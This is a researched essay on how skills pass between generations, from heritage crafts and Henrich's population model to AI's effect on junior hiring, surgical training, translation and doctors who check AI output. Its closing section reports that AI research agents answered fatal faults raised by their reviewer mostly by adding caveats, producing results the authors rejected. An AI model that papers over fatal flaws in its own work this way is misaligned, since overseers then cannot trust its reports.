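Even makers with plenty of orders struggle to train learners, because every hour of teaching delays an order. Makers with few orders have time to teach but can't pay a learner or offer a job afterward. In *A break with tradition*, Hill interviewed an armor maker who wouldn't consider an apprentice because he had deadlines to meet. She also reports that 98 percent of heritage craft businesses have ten or fewer employees, so hardly any can leave the teaching to a colleague. The makers ArtsProfessional describes all ran viable businesses but still couldn't afford to train someone in their craft. One took on a business trainee instead, because she could get funding for that.

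A short film about a craftsman at Wright's firm spread online in 2014 and brought in many orders, but the company struggled to fill them and went into receivership in 2018. New owners bought it, kept the old craftsmen and had them teach beginners. The firm had enough customers before the sale, but someone with capital had to pay for the years of training.

Makers could in principle charge more and use the money to teach. METI reports that many Japanese workshops don't set prices that cover their time and skill, and are afraid to raise them while similar goods sell for less. Some turn away people who ask to learn because, they say, the craft doesn't pay. In a survey quoted in METI's *令和５年度製造基盤技術実態等調査* (2024), one respondent said that successors would appear on their own if there were enough work. But a member of an expert committee said in the same report that some districts have orders and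 nobody to fill them. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications found that some districts had taught newcomers the craft, but local workshops couldn't afford to hire them.

Small trades also fit badly into training systems built for large ones. A craft with 150 makers and 30-year careers needs five new makers a year, and a college can't easily run a class for five. Hill reports that English organ builders spent eight years getting an apprenticeship approved, then four more finding a college, which later decided it couldn't commit to the course. Approved apprenticeships in organ building and watchmaking had each existed for five years without enrolling anyone.

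The British government has since agreed to pay for all apprenticeship training for people under 25 at small employers from August 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crafts*. The funding covers the course, where one exists, but not the learner's wages or the income the maker loses by turning down orders while teaching.

### Companies that pay for training

Some sellers of expensive handwork train people on a large scale. Hermès, the French handbag maker, opened a school in 2021 that awards a national certificate in leatherwork. LVMH, which owns Louis Vuitton, has run apprenticeships with partner schools since 2014. Rolex has funded a tuition-free school for watchmakers in Pennsylvania since 2001.

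These companies can recover the cost of training in ways that Robin Wood couldn't. Hermès has an operating margin of about 40 percent, and it sells mostly through its own shops, so it keeps the share that would otherwise go to a retailer. It can also spread the cost of a school over thousands of leatherworkers. Those who leave take their skills with them, but they can't use the Hermès name, so the customers stay with the company. Buyers who pay for the brand may therefore do more for training than those who seek out an individual maker.

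But companies train people for the work they need done, and the Rolex school mainly prepares students to service watches, not to design or build them. Bertram lists this shift from making things to repairing them as one way crafts lose skills. Stephen Forsey, an independent Swiss watchmaker, says in News Sniffer's *Just How Endangered Is Watchmaking?* that industry wants quicker training and so "you cut out foundational skills", even in Switzerland. A trade can therefore have well-funded schools and growing employment while the full skill survives in only a few independent workshops.

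Large companies also depend on small ones that can't train anyone. According to the Goldsmiths' Centre's *Helen Dobson*, silver spinning, chasing and hand engraving may disappear from Britain's jewelry trade, along with parts of its supply chain. A silver company may need an engraver for only a few days a month, so it has little reason to pay for three years of training.

### How small a group can keep a skill

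In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model of how a group can lose a skill that everyone in it wants to keep. His example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its roughly 4,000 inhabitants had a much simpler set of tools than mainland Australians. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools that later ones did not. Henrich argued that Tasmania had too few people to maintain the more difficult skills.

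In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, and the typical shortfall is α, which is larger for harder skills. Results also vary by an amount β, because some learners are lucky or talented. Occasionally one does better than the model, and the next generation copies that person. A large group produces more of these exceptions. If N is the number of people in the group and ln is the natural logarithm, average skill changes in each generation by

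β(ln N + 0.577) − α.

Skill improves when this is positive and declines when it is negative. The smallest group that can hold its level is

N = e^(α/β − 0.577).

| Difficulty relative to variation (α/β) | Smallest group that keeps the skill |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 83 |
| 7 | 616 |

Sustaining a modestly harder craft requires a much larger group of practitioners. If the group is too small, its skill declines until the work is simple enough to copy reliably. People may still practice the craft at a lower standard, so a count of practitioners would not reveal the loss.

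Nobody seems to have measured α or β for a real craft, so we can't use the model to calculate whether 20 watchmakers are enough. It is useful mainly for showing what the answer depends on. For example, a larger trade has an advantage only when learners can find out who is best and learn from them. If each apprentice can copy only their own master, the ln N term disappears.

Laboratory experiments partly support the model. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) showed groups of 2 to 16 players how to make an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net in a computer game. Over repeated rounds, players could copy successful members of their group. Larger groups were more likely to keep both skills, and the fishing net deteriorated most in the small groups. In a 2014 study by Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and others, an expert taught the first participants to tie a set of difficult knots, and each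 later generation of participants learned from the one before. Skill fell further when learners could study only one predecessor than when they could study five.

Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2019) found the reverse with paper airplanes. The planes improved over generations when each learner got advice from one predecessor, but not when the advice came from two or four, perhaps because there was too much to take in. All of these tasks took minutes or hours to learn. An apprentice who spends four years beside one master has far more chances to correct mistakes, which would make α smaller and let a smaller group keep the skill.

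Krist Vaesen and colleagues criticized the theory more broadly in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that people in small-scale societies often learn from their parents rather than from the best practitioner, and that the results of such models depend heavily on who copies whom. They also cited studies of hunter-gatherers in which larger populations did not have more complex tools, and disputed the archaeological evidence, including Tasmania's. Henrich and others replied that the critics had misread the theory. In a 2010 study of ten Pacific island societies, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd had found more kinds of fishing tools where there were more people, especially where the islanders had more contact with other groups.

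Vaesen and colleagues make a strong case against using population size to explain prehistory. Their argument about learning from parents also applies to many crafts, because apprentices usually learn from whoever will take them. But even if Henrich is wrong about how population size affects average skill, a trade with five members can lose a technique when one person dies.

### Knowledge that leaves with its holders

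*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, examined how far skills could be lost in a field with huge budgets and extensive written records. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories. The physics was well known and the designers had powerful computer programs, but these only approximated an explosion. Designers had to judge when to trust the results, and had learned to do so by working with experienced colleagues and seeing their designs tested. MacKenzie and Spinardi also noted that countries developing the bomb later had found it hard, even when they had information from earlier weapons programs.

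They concluded that nuclear weapons could in a sense be uninvented if designers stopped working and trained no successors. People could invent the weapons again, helped by knowing that it was possible, but they would have to redo much of the work instead of reading how to do it.

A later case fits this argument. In the 2000s the United States tried to resume production of Fogbank, a classified material used in some warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency in charge had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The new material didn't work properly at first. Engineers eventually found that the original process had depended on an impurity that modern suppliers removed from one of the ingredients. The first producers hadn't known this, so they couldn't have written it down or taught it to anyone.

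Lost craft skills sometimes return, although Lord Freyberg told the House of Lords that, "once lost", they are gone for ever. The last professional bowl turner to use a foot-powered lathe died in 1958 without training anyone. Robin Wood revived the trade decades later by working out the techniques himself. He made his own tools because the only ones left were in museums. A glassblower is now trying to revive mouth-blown flat glass, which Heritage Crafts had thought lost.

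Wood could compare his bowls with old ones, and a bad bowl wasted only a piece of timber. Weapons designers can't learn that way under a ban on nuclear tests. A lost skill is probably easiest to recover when good examples survive and beginners can see their mistakes quickly and make many of them without losing much.

### Amateurs and public money

Most people who knit or embroider don't sell their work, and both crafts are on the 2017 list of viable crafts. Amateurs don't need customers, so cheap machine-made goods can't force them to stop. Amateurs also pay professionals to teach them. According to Wood, fewer than one in ten British craftspeople entered their craft through an apprenticeship, and the vast majority taught themselves.

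Amateurs usually lack practice. Someone who works at a craft for four hours a week gets about 200 hours of practice a year, while a full-time maker gets perhaps 1,800, or nine times as many. Japan's title of certified traditional craftsperson requires at least twelve years of professional experience, according to *令和７年度 事業計画書 収支予算書* (Association for the Promotion of Traditional Craft Industries, 2025). An amateur practicing four hours a week would need about 108 years to get the same amount of practice.

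Bertram says that non-professionals aren't necessarily less skilled, but reports that standards can slip because courses of a day or two teach only the basics and some of their teachers have had little training themselves. A craft could then have thousands of enthusiasts but hardly anyone who can do its most difficult work. This resembles the decline in Henrich's model, though the cause is too little time with good teachers rather than too few people.

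Public money can pay for masters' time to maintain their skills and train successors. Japan's best-known scheme for this began in the 1950s and supports masters popularly known as Living National Treasures. There are at most 116 at a time, in crafts and performing arts, and each receives ¥2 million a year. The total is about ¥230 million, which is small compared with the ¥105 billion that the designated crafts produce. The scheme can help a few pupils learn a skill at the highest level. It could not have prevented the fall in craft employment since 1979, because it doesn't find customers or pay ordinary makers' wages.

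Governments and institutions can also be customers. In METI's 2024 report, a committee member cited the Ise shrine, which carpenters rebuild every 20 years, as a model of complete transmission. Someone who first works on it at 20 can return at 40 as an experienced carpenter and at 60 as a teacher. Because the shrine needs new buildings on a fixed schedule, the work and the learning can continue regardless of the market for handmade goods. Lord Lingfield similarly proposed that contracts for the coming restoration of the British Parliament oblige firms to employ and teach apprentices.

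Without such a customer, a craft's rescue often depends on luck. Baroness Warwick described how rush-seated chair making nearly ended in Britain when its last full-time maker there retired. Hugo Burge, a wealthy estate owner, paid for two apprenticeships, and two young makers now carry on the craft.

A few people like Burge could train enough makers for very small crafts. Lord Freyberg asked for a fund of £10 million a year. At £90,000 per new maker, the figure assumed for the invented craft, the fund would train about 110 people a year, or two for every three of the 165 crafts at risk on the Red List. With 30-year careers, that would maintain about 20 practitioners in each craft. The fund would work only if all of them could find enough customers to make a living, or if somebody kept paying them to practice.

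## How training in the professions is changing under AI

Most craft workshops can't afford apprentices because teaching costs more than the apprentice's work brings in. Law firms, banks and hospitals have trained beginners in large numbers for decades, largely because they can sell beginners' work. AI threatens this arrangement by doing the same work for much less.

### How juniors have paid for their training

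In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that can bill a first-year lawyer's contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour. At 2,000 hours a year, that comes to between $800,000 and $1.2 million, several times the starting salary of about $225,000 at the largest American firms. The difference covers overheads, partners' profits and the time senior lawyers spend correcting the beginner's work. If the lawyer later leaves for a competitor, the firm has already earned its money back.

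A junior lawyer's work produces documents for clients and gradually makes the lawyer better. In *the apprenticeship cliff*, The Slow Panic describes how an analyst starts to recognize a number copied from the wrong year. Employers pay for the documents and get the expertise as a by-product, so they may not notice losing it when a machine produces the documents.

Clients do not hire law firms to train beginners. In a 2011 survey by the Association of Corporate Counsel for The Wall Street Journal, more than 20 percent of 366 corporate legal departments said they refused, in at least some matters, to pay for work by first- or second-year lawyers. They objected even though they had no AI alternative. Law firms kept entry-level jobs open by selling juniors' hours together with the partner's reputation. A preference for human lawyers helps beginners only if partners still need juniors' work.

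### When AI does the junior's work

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo model the bargain between a trainee and a senior professional. The trainee has no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so they pay by working for less than their work is worth. The senior wants to spread the teaching out, because the cheap labor ends once the trainee has nothing left to learn. But if the teaching is too slow, the trainee will leave and sell the skills they already have.

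A simple version shows how the numbers work. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces work worth 100 a year, the trainee hands over everything they produce until they qualify, and both discount future income at 20 percent a year. The trainee will stay only if their skill also grows at 20 percent a year. To reach 100 after T years, they have to start at 100e^(−0.2T), so the senior quickly teaches them that much and then slows down. The present value of what the senior collects is

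100 × T × e^(−0.2T).

More years of training mean more years of cheap labor, but the trainee starts at a lower level. The best compromise is five years, with the trainee starting at 100/e, or about 37. (The number e is about 2.72.)

Suppose AI does all work below a certain level almost for free. If that level is under 37, the bargain doesn't change, because trainees pass it at the start. If it is higher, the senior has to bring the trainee up to the AI's level before the trainee's work is worth anything, which leaves less to teach in exchange for cheap labor.

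| Level of work AI can do | Expert's output relative to that level | Length of training | Value to the senior, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 or less | 2.72 or more | 5 years | 100% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.5 years | 94% |
| 67 | 1.5 | 2 years | 74% |
| 80 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | 49% |
| 91 | 1.1 | 0.5 years | 24% |

*Training in the Age of AI* calls the second column the expertise leverage ratio. Its main result is that training is certain to be at least as profitable as before AI if the ratio is above e. Training can still be worthwhile below e, and in this example the senior loses only 6 percent at a ratio of 2. Training stops being worthwhile when its value to the senior no longer covers the cost of hiring and supervising the trainee. Firms that made little from trainees before AI will reach that point first.

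AI can also make experts more productive. If AI can do all work up to a level of 50 but raises a trained lawyer's output to 150, the lawyer produces three times what AI does alone, and training is worth 50% more than before. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes a race between a rising floor, which is what AI can do alone, and a rising ceiling, which is what experts can do with its help.

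A premium for human work could also support training. If clients paid extra only for established experts, trainees would have a reason to accept low pay for longer in the hope of earning that premium later. If clients also paid extra for beginners' work, such as a contract review, beginners could sell work that AI does equally well. The 2011 survey suggests that clients would be much less willing to pay extra for beginners' work.

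### Who learns from whom

Even if every beginner still finds a job, expertise can suffer because more of them learn from mediocre seniors. The economist Enrique Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models a profession in which everyone spends one period as a novice and the next as an expert. An expert with skill q needs N routine tasks done. Machines do I of them and novices do the rest, so the expert's output is

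q × m^I × h^(N−I),

where m is the productivity of machines and h, which is lower, is that of novices. Each novice works for one expert and ends up with exactly that expert's skill.

In Ide's numerical example, each working expert takes on 1.7 novices, so the best 59 percent of experts are enough to employ every novice. If machines take over another half a task, each expert needs only 1.2 novices, and it takes the best 83 percent of experts to employ them all. Nobody is out of work, but some novices who would have learned from a very good expert learn from a weaker one instead, and they later pass on the weaker skills.

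In the long run, output grows in each generation by a factor of

(N − I)^θ,

where θ is larger when exceptional skill is more common. With Ide's value of 0.5, the extra automation cuts growth from about 30 to about 10 percent per generation. Output still jumps by 68 percent at first, because machines do the automated tasks better and more experts can now find novices to work for them. After three generations it is back to roughly where it would have been without the extra automation, and after that it is lower.

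In Ide's model, expertise stops growing when each expert trains only one novice, because the best experts then pass their skills to no more people than the worst do. If experts train fewer than one novice each on average, some novices find no mentor. Ide assumes that novices copy their mentors perfectly, but in Henrich's model of how groups lose skills, most copies are worse than the original. If that is also true in law or medicine, expertise would start to decline while experts were still training slightly more than one novice each.

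Firms may automate too much even if they judge their own interests correctly. The best experts have more applicants than training places. Novices would pay for a place out of their future earnings, but they don't have the money yet and wages can't fall below zero. The experts therefore ignore part of what a place is worth to novices. Whether society loses overall depends on how much weight it gives to later generations.

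But if AI saves the best experts so much time that they take on many more projects, they may train more novices than before, even with fewer on each project. New kinds of work that need people would have a similar effect. Ide thinks early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but acknowledges that nobody has systematically tracked where displaced juniors go.

### Are employers hiring fewer beginners?

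The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses its data to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up or do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent.

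Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and starting pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, but employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help them work.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) compare American firms that adopted generative AI with those that did not, using data, updated in May 2026, from the online résumés of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to build the technology into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. Junior employment at these firms followed the same trend as at other firms until the end of 2022, then fell by about 9 percent relative to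 the others within six quarters, while senior employment continued on its previous path. The result was about the same when they compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, which rules out any cause that affected the whole firm equally.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also examined the tasks listed in job advertisements. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in junior jobs, but there was little sign of senior tasks moving into those jobs. This is evidence against the hopeful version of Garicano and Rayo's story, in which beginners skip the menial work and start on something more advanced. Promotions rose, but only slightly.

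The fall in hiring began within months of ChatGPT's release, probably too early for AI to have replaced many people. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon. If firms overestimated AI, hiring could recover, although people who missed their first job in 2023 may by then have chosen another career.

### Interest rates, remote work and education

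*Looking for the Ladder*, by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, attributes the fall in hiring to interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began to raise in March 2022. Job advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked that March and April, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared, and junior and senior advertisements then fell roughly in parallel. A general hiring freeze can look like a loss of young workers in particular. If a firm with equal numbers at every age from 22 to 65 hires nobody for a year, its group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because one year's workers turn 26 and nobody replaces them at 22.

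Google sells AI and benefits if people don't blame AI for lost jobs, but the point about timing is a good one, because AI can't explain a fall in hiring in the spring of 2022. Interest rates, however, don't easily explain why the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates, their estimate for young workers hardly changed. Their earlier reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), reports that with the fullest controls the decline is statistically clear only from 2024, a more plausible date for an effect of AI.

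Remote work is a stronger rival explanation because many of the jobs that AI can do are also jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The broken ladder*, use data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. When they consider AI and remote work separately, high exposure to either predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they include both, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP data and found that AI still predicted a decline, so the answer seems to depend on the data.

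If remote work rather than AI is causing the decline in early-career hiring, the training problem is still real but easier to fix. Beginners learn less when they don't sit near experienced colleagues, which makes hiring them less attractive. A summary from the University of Warwick, *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*, suggests that employers could redesign hybrid work around mentoring.

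Accounting for education weakens the AI explanation more than accounting for interest rates does. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates reduces the estimated effect on young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI from 18 percentage points to 9. Graduates may have fared badly for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is also especially good at what colleges teach, so this comparison may remove part of the effect it is meant to measure.

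The size of the effect across the whole economy is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind those in the least exposed fifth by 13 points in the ADP data but by only 2 in a national survey, a difference that could be due to chance. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found essentially no effect of AI on earnings or hours, and no sign that it caused the decline in early-career jobs there. However, the two American sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, with 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. These sectors include many of the jobs in which people learn to check contracts, accounts and code. I think AI probably explains part of the decline there, but nobody has convincingly measured its share.

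### Surgical trainees and the robot

A beginner who gets a job may still not get to practice. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), the technology scholar Matt Beane spent two years observing robotic and traditional surgery at five sites, and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

Traditional open surgery needs more than one pair of hands. A trainee starts by holding back tissue, then stitches, and over time takes over larger parts of the operation while the senior surgeon helps. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon sits at a console and controls the instruments alone. Letting the trainee operate is optional and slows the operation. Many trainees mostly watched, and only a minority became competent with the robot.

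Surgical trainees who succeeded often had to bend the rules. They specialized in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training. They practiced on simulators and studied recordings of operations when their teachers thought they should be learning in the operating room. They also operated with less supervision than hospital policy required. These practices may have helped their skills, but they are a worrying way to train surgeons.

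In *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology*, Beane imagines a sculptor's apprentice in ancient Athens who hauls marble all day and watches the master. The sculptor needed that help, but a surgeon with a robot can operate without the trainee's. Trainees became less necessary even though demand for human surgeons was as strong as ever, since a surgeon must still control the robot. Patients also want an experienced surgeon at the console, which gives the hospital another reason to keep the trainee away from it.

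### Artists

The evidence on artists' jobs is less alarming than the sales records of stock images and illustrations. In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, Makridis (2025) uses American data from 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations more and less exposed to language models. He finds little evidence that exposure reduced earnings through 2023, though some estimates show weaker employment growth in the more exposed occupations in 2023. Artists who used AI tended to use it for ideas and creative support, which is more consistent with a change in how they work than with immediate harm.

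Makridis's data aren't well suited to finding harm to beginners. His measure of exposure is based on language models, which may affect writers more than illustrators. One of his two main sources surveys employers and leaves out the self-employed, who include many artists. The other classifies people by their main job, so if a waiter who sold a few drawings a month can no longer sell them, he isn't counted as an artist who lost work. Average earnings can also hold up because beginners have left. The records from Pixiv and the stock-image market do include these small sellers, and human artists lost ground in both. Makridis's results suggest that established artists were coping in 2023, but they don't show that new ones could still get started.

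### Translation

Translators have worked with usable machine translation for longer than most professions have worked with AI. Their work divides fairly neatly into prestigious literary translation, a large market for correcting machine output, and routine jobs such as manuals and product descriptions. Beginners traditionally learned on the routine jobs, and a more experienced translator revised their drafts.

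The number of translator jobs grew more slowly than it might have, even before ChatGPT. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared 695 local labor markets in the United States and found that translator employment grew less where people used Google Translate more. They estimated in 2025 that the country would otherwise have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. Politico reported in 2023 that the European Commission's translation staff had shrunk by 17 percent in ten years, although the Commission was translating more pages.

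The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members in January 2024, and 787 writers, illustrators and translators replied. Of the translators, 36 percent said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced the value of their income. Members with complaints may have been more likely to reply. American government figures are less bleak. Median pay for interpreters and translators was $59,440 in May 2024, and the number of jobs was expected to grow slowly over the following decade. But these figures combine translators with interpreters, who work face to face in hospitals and courts.

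Much of the remaining commercial work is *post-editing*, in which a person corrects a machine's translation, usually for less per word. A translator who writes 2,500 words a day at 10 cents a word earns $250. At 5 cents a word for post-editing, the translator must get through 5,000 words a day to earn the same amount, which leaves little time to look up a doubtful term or ask a colleague about it.

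People who start out in post-editing learn to find a machine's mistakes, but they probably won't learn the whole craft of translation. ISO 18587, the international standard for post-editing, requires a translation degree, a different degree and two years of experience, or five years of experience. The experience can be in post-editing itself, so someone could qualify without having produced many translations of their own. Ana Guerberof-Arenas and Antonio Toral found that literary translations made from scratch were more creative than post-edited ones. This suggests that even professionals stay close to the machine's output, and a beginner who has never worked out a translation alone has even less reason to depart from it.

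Literary translation is where buyers most clearly value the person doing the work. The International Booker Prize divides its £50,000 equally between author and translator, and some readers follow particular translators. But British publishers have typically paid only around £100 per thousand words, or about £8,000 for an 80,000-word novel. A translator who takes four months per novel and always has another waiting earns £24,000 a year. Many literary translators have therefore relied on commercial translation or teaching to support themselves. When commercial work shrinks, people without savings may have to give up before they translate their first novel.

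Publishers are also testing AI on the books that new translators could most easily get hired to translate. The Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning announced a trial in 2024 that covered commercial fiction but not literary titles. In December 2025, French translators' organizations reported that HarperCollins France was ending its work with dozens of translators of Harlequin romances and turning to a company that has people correct machine translations. Such changes have little effect on prizewinning translators, but they deprive beginners of a chance to learn how to sustain a voice for 300 pages. In Britain, the National Centre for Writing pairs some new literary translators with experienced ones. Like the chair makers' wealthy sponsor, it supports early training that customers don't pay for.

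Fewer students are preparing to become translators and interpreters. Enrollment in foreign-language courses at American colleges fell by 16.6 percent between 2016 and 2021, according to the Modern Language Association, though this was before ChatGPT and most of those students never planned to translate for a living. But in August 2025, after years of falling enrollment and financial losses, Middlebury College announced that it would close the residential graduate programs at its institute in Monterey, California, one of the country's best-known schools for translators and interpreters. People who expect a profession to shrink stop entering it, just as photographers left the stock-image market before any AI images arrived, and the schools that could train a later generation close.

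### Practice without paying clients

The most hopeful reply is that beginners no longer need paid routine work, because AI can give them unlimited practice and a patient teacher. This already seems to work to some extent in customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support agents, some of whom used an AI tool that suggested replies. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. Agents who had used the tool also kept some of their improvement when it was out of service, which suggests they had learned from it. The tool had picked up habits of the best agents from recorded conversations, including some that those agents might not have been able to explain. Tacit knowledge may therefore be easier to pass on than Polanyi thought, at least where a company records thousands of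 conversations and their outcomes.

Whether people learn from AI depends heavily on how they use it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm, though its users did no better on the exam than students who had practiced without AI. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar problem among 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar library. Those who could use AI didn't finish their tasks significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67 percent for the others.

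In an experiment at Harvard by Gregory Kestin and colleagues, physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully built AI tutor as from a class taught with active-learning methods. This result may not carry over to professional training, because physics problems have known answers and professional judgments often don't. A trainee lawyer, for example, has to learn which clauses in a contract will matter if the deal goes wrong, and may not find out for years.

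Some of the best evidence on simulation comes from nursing. In a study published in 2014, Jennifer Hayden and colleagues randomly assigned students at ten American nursing programs to spend up to 10 percent, 25 percent or 50 percent of their clinical hours in simulations. The groups did about equally well at the end of the program, and managers rated them similarly during their first six months of work. This supports Gan and Gan's view that learners don't need every task that people used to learn from. But every group still spent at least half of its clinical hours with real patients, and the simulations were high-quality, with trained staff.

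Simulation also doesn't solve the financial problem in Garicano and Rayo's model. A junior lawyer who reviews invented contracts instead of real ones produces nothing a client will buy, but still has to pay rent. AI can make the teacher and the exercises almost free, but the trainee's time then becomes the main cost. At $60,000 a year in living costs and fees, three years of full-time practice would cost $180,000 per person. Students might borrow that much if they expected to become well-paid experts, but not if they thought AI might do the whole job by the time they finished.

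Governments could help pay for training. Garicano points to Singapore, which refunds employers up to 90 percent of wage costs for certified training. In the United States, Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, already covers part of the cost of training doctors in hospitals, spending more than $10 billion a year. A hospital can therefore afford to keep a trainee radiologist whose readings a machine could produce for less. Law firms and translation agencies get no comparable subsidy, so their beginners depend much more on clients who will pay for their work.

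## Whether the skills buyers pay for are those that AI oversight needs

Money for training helps oversight only if trainees learn to find an AI system's mistakes. Medicine has the best evidence on what that requires, because doctors have worked alongside detection software for years and researchers can count what the doctors miss.

### How working with AI affects doctors

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks anything on the screen that looks like one. In late 2021 four Polish clinics began using such software on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the clinics adopted the software with those done without it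 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so the drop was not due to beginners relying on the software.

The fall could have other causes. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with more examinations to do may hurry, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients in the two periods probably differed in ways the analysis didn't adjust for. The two clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, possibly because their rates that autumn had been unusually high by chance.

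Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, a smaller share than before they had it. Something besides lost skill may have lowered detection. Budzyń and colleagues suspect instead that trials have made the software look better than it is by comparing it with doctors it had already made less careful.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before, during and after their use of detection software. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimeters across.

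| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it but doesn't seem to have taught them much. Their apparent gain afterward disappears once the analysis accounts for differences between doctors, because the three with the lowest rates at the start did few of the later examinations. With such small numbers, the trial could also have missed a modest loss of skill. Detection without AI also held steady in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls reassuring, but doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

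The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. The Norwegian doctors were no longer using the software when they were tested, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may wear off once doctors stop using the software. In that case, the Polish doctors still had the skill but were not looking as hard. That would still be a problem for oversight, because an overseer has to pay attention while the machine is running.

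Experience helps people resist a machine's mistakes, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists rated around 80 percent of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 20 percent correctly, compared with 46 percent for very experienced ones. The suggestions in the experiment were wrong far more often than a real product's would be.

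Knowing about AI in general may be a poor substitute. Sánchez also reports a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Those given deliberately flawed advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat.

Even an excellent doctor cannot detect some AI failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of the cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time and could not have worked out these error rates at the bedside. Finding the problem took people who could analyze records, a skill that patients never see and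 have no reason to pay extra for.

### When an expert's check still helps

Research is harder to check than a marked spot on a screen. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days and a $3,000 budget for running the model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves, but the original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had concluded from a few failed ideas that nothing of that kind could work.

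AI reviewers had flagged many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but it listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The human authors knew which faults were fatal, presumably because they had spent months on the same questions.

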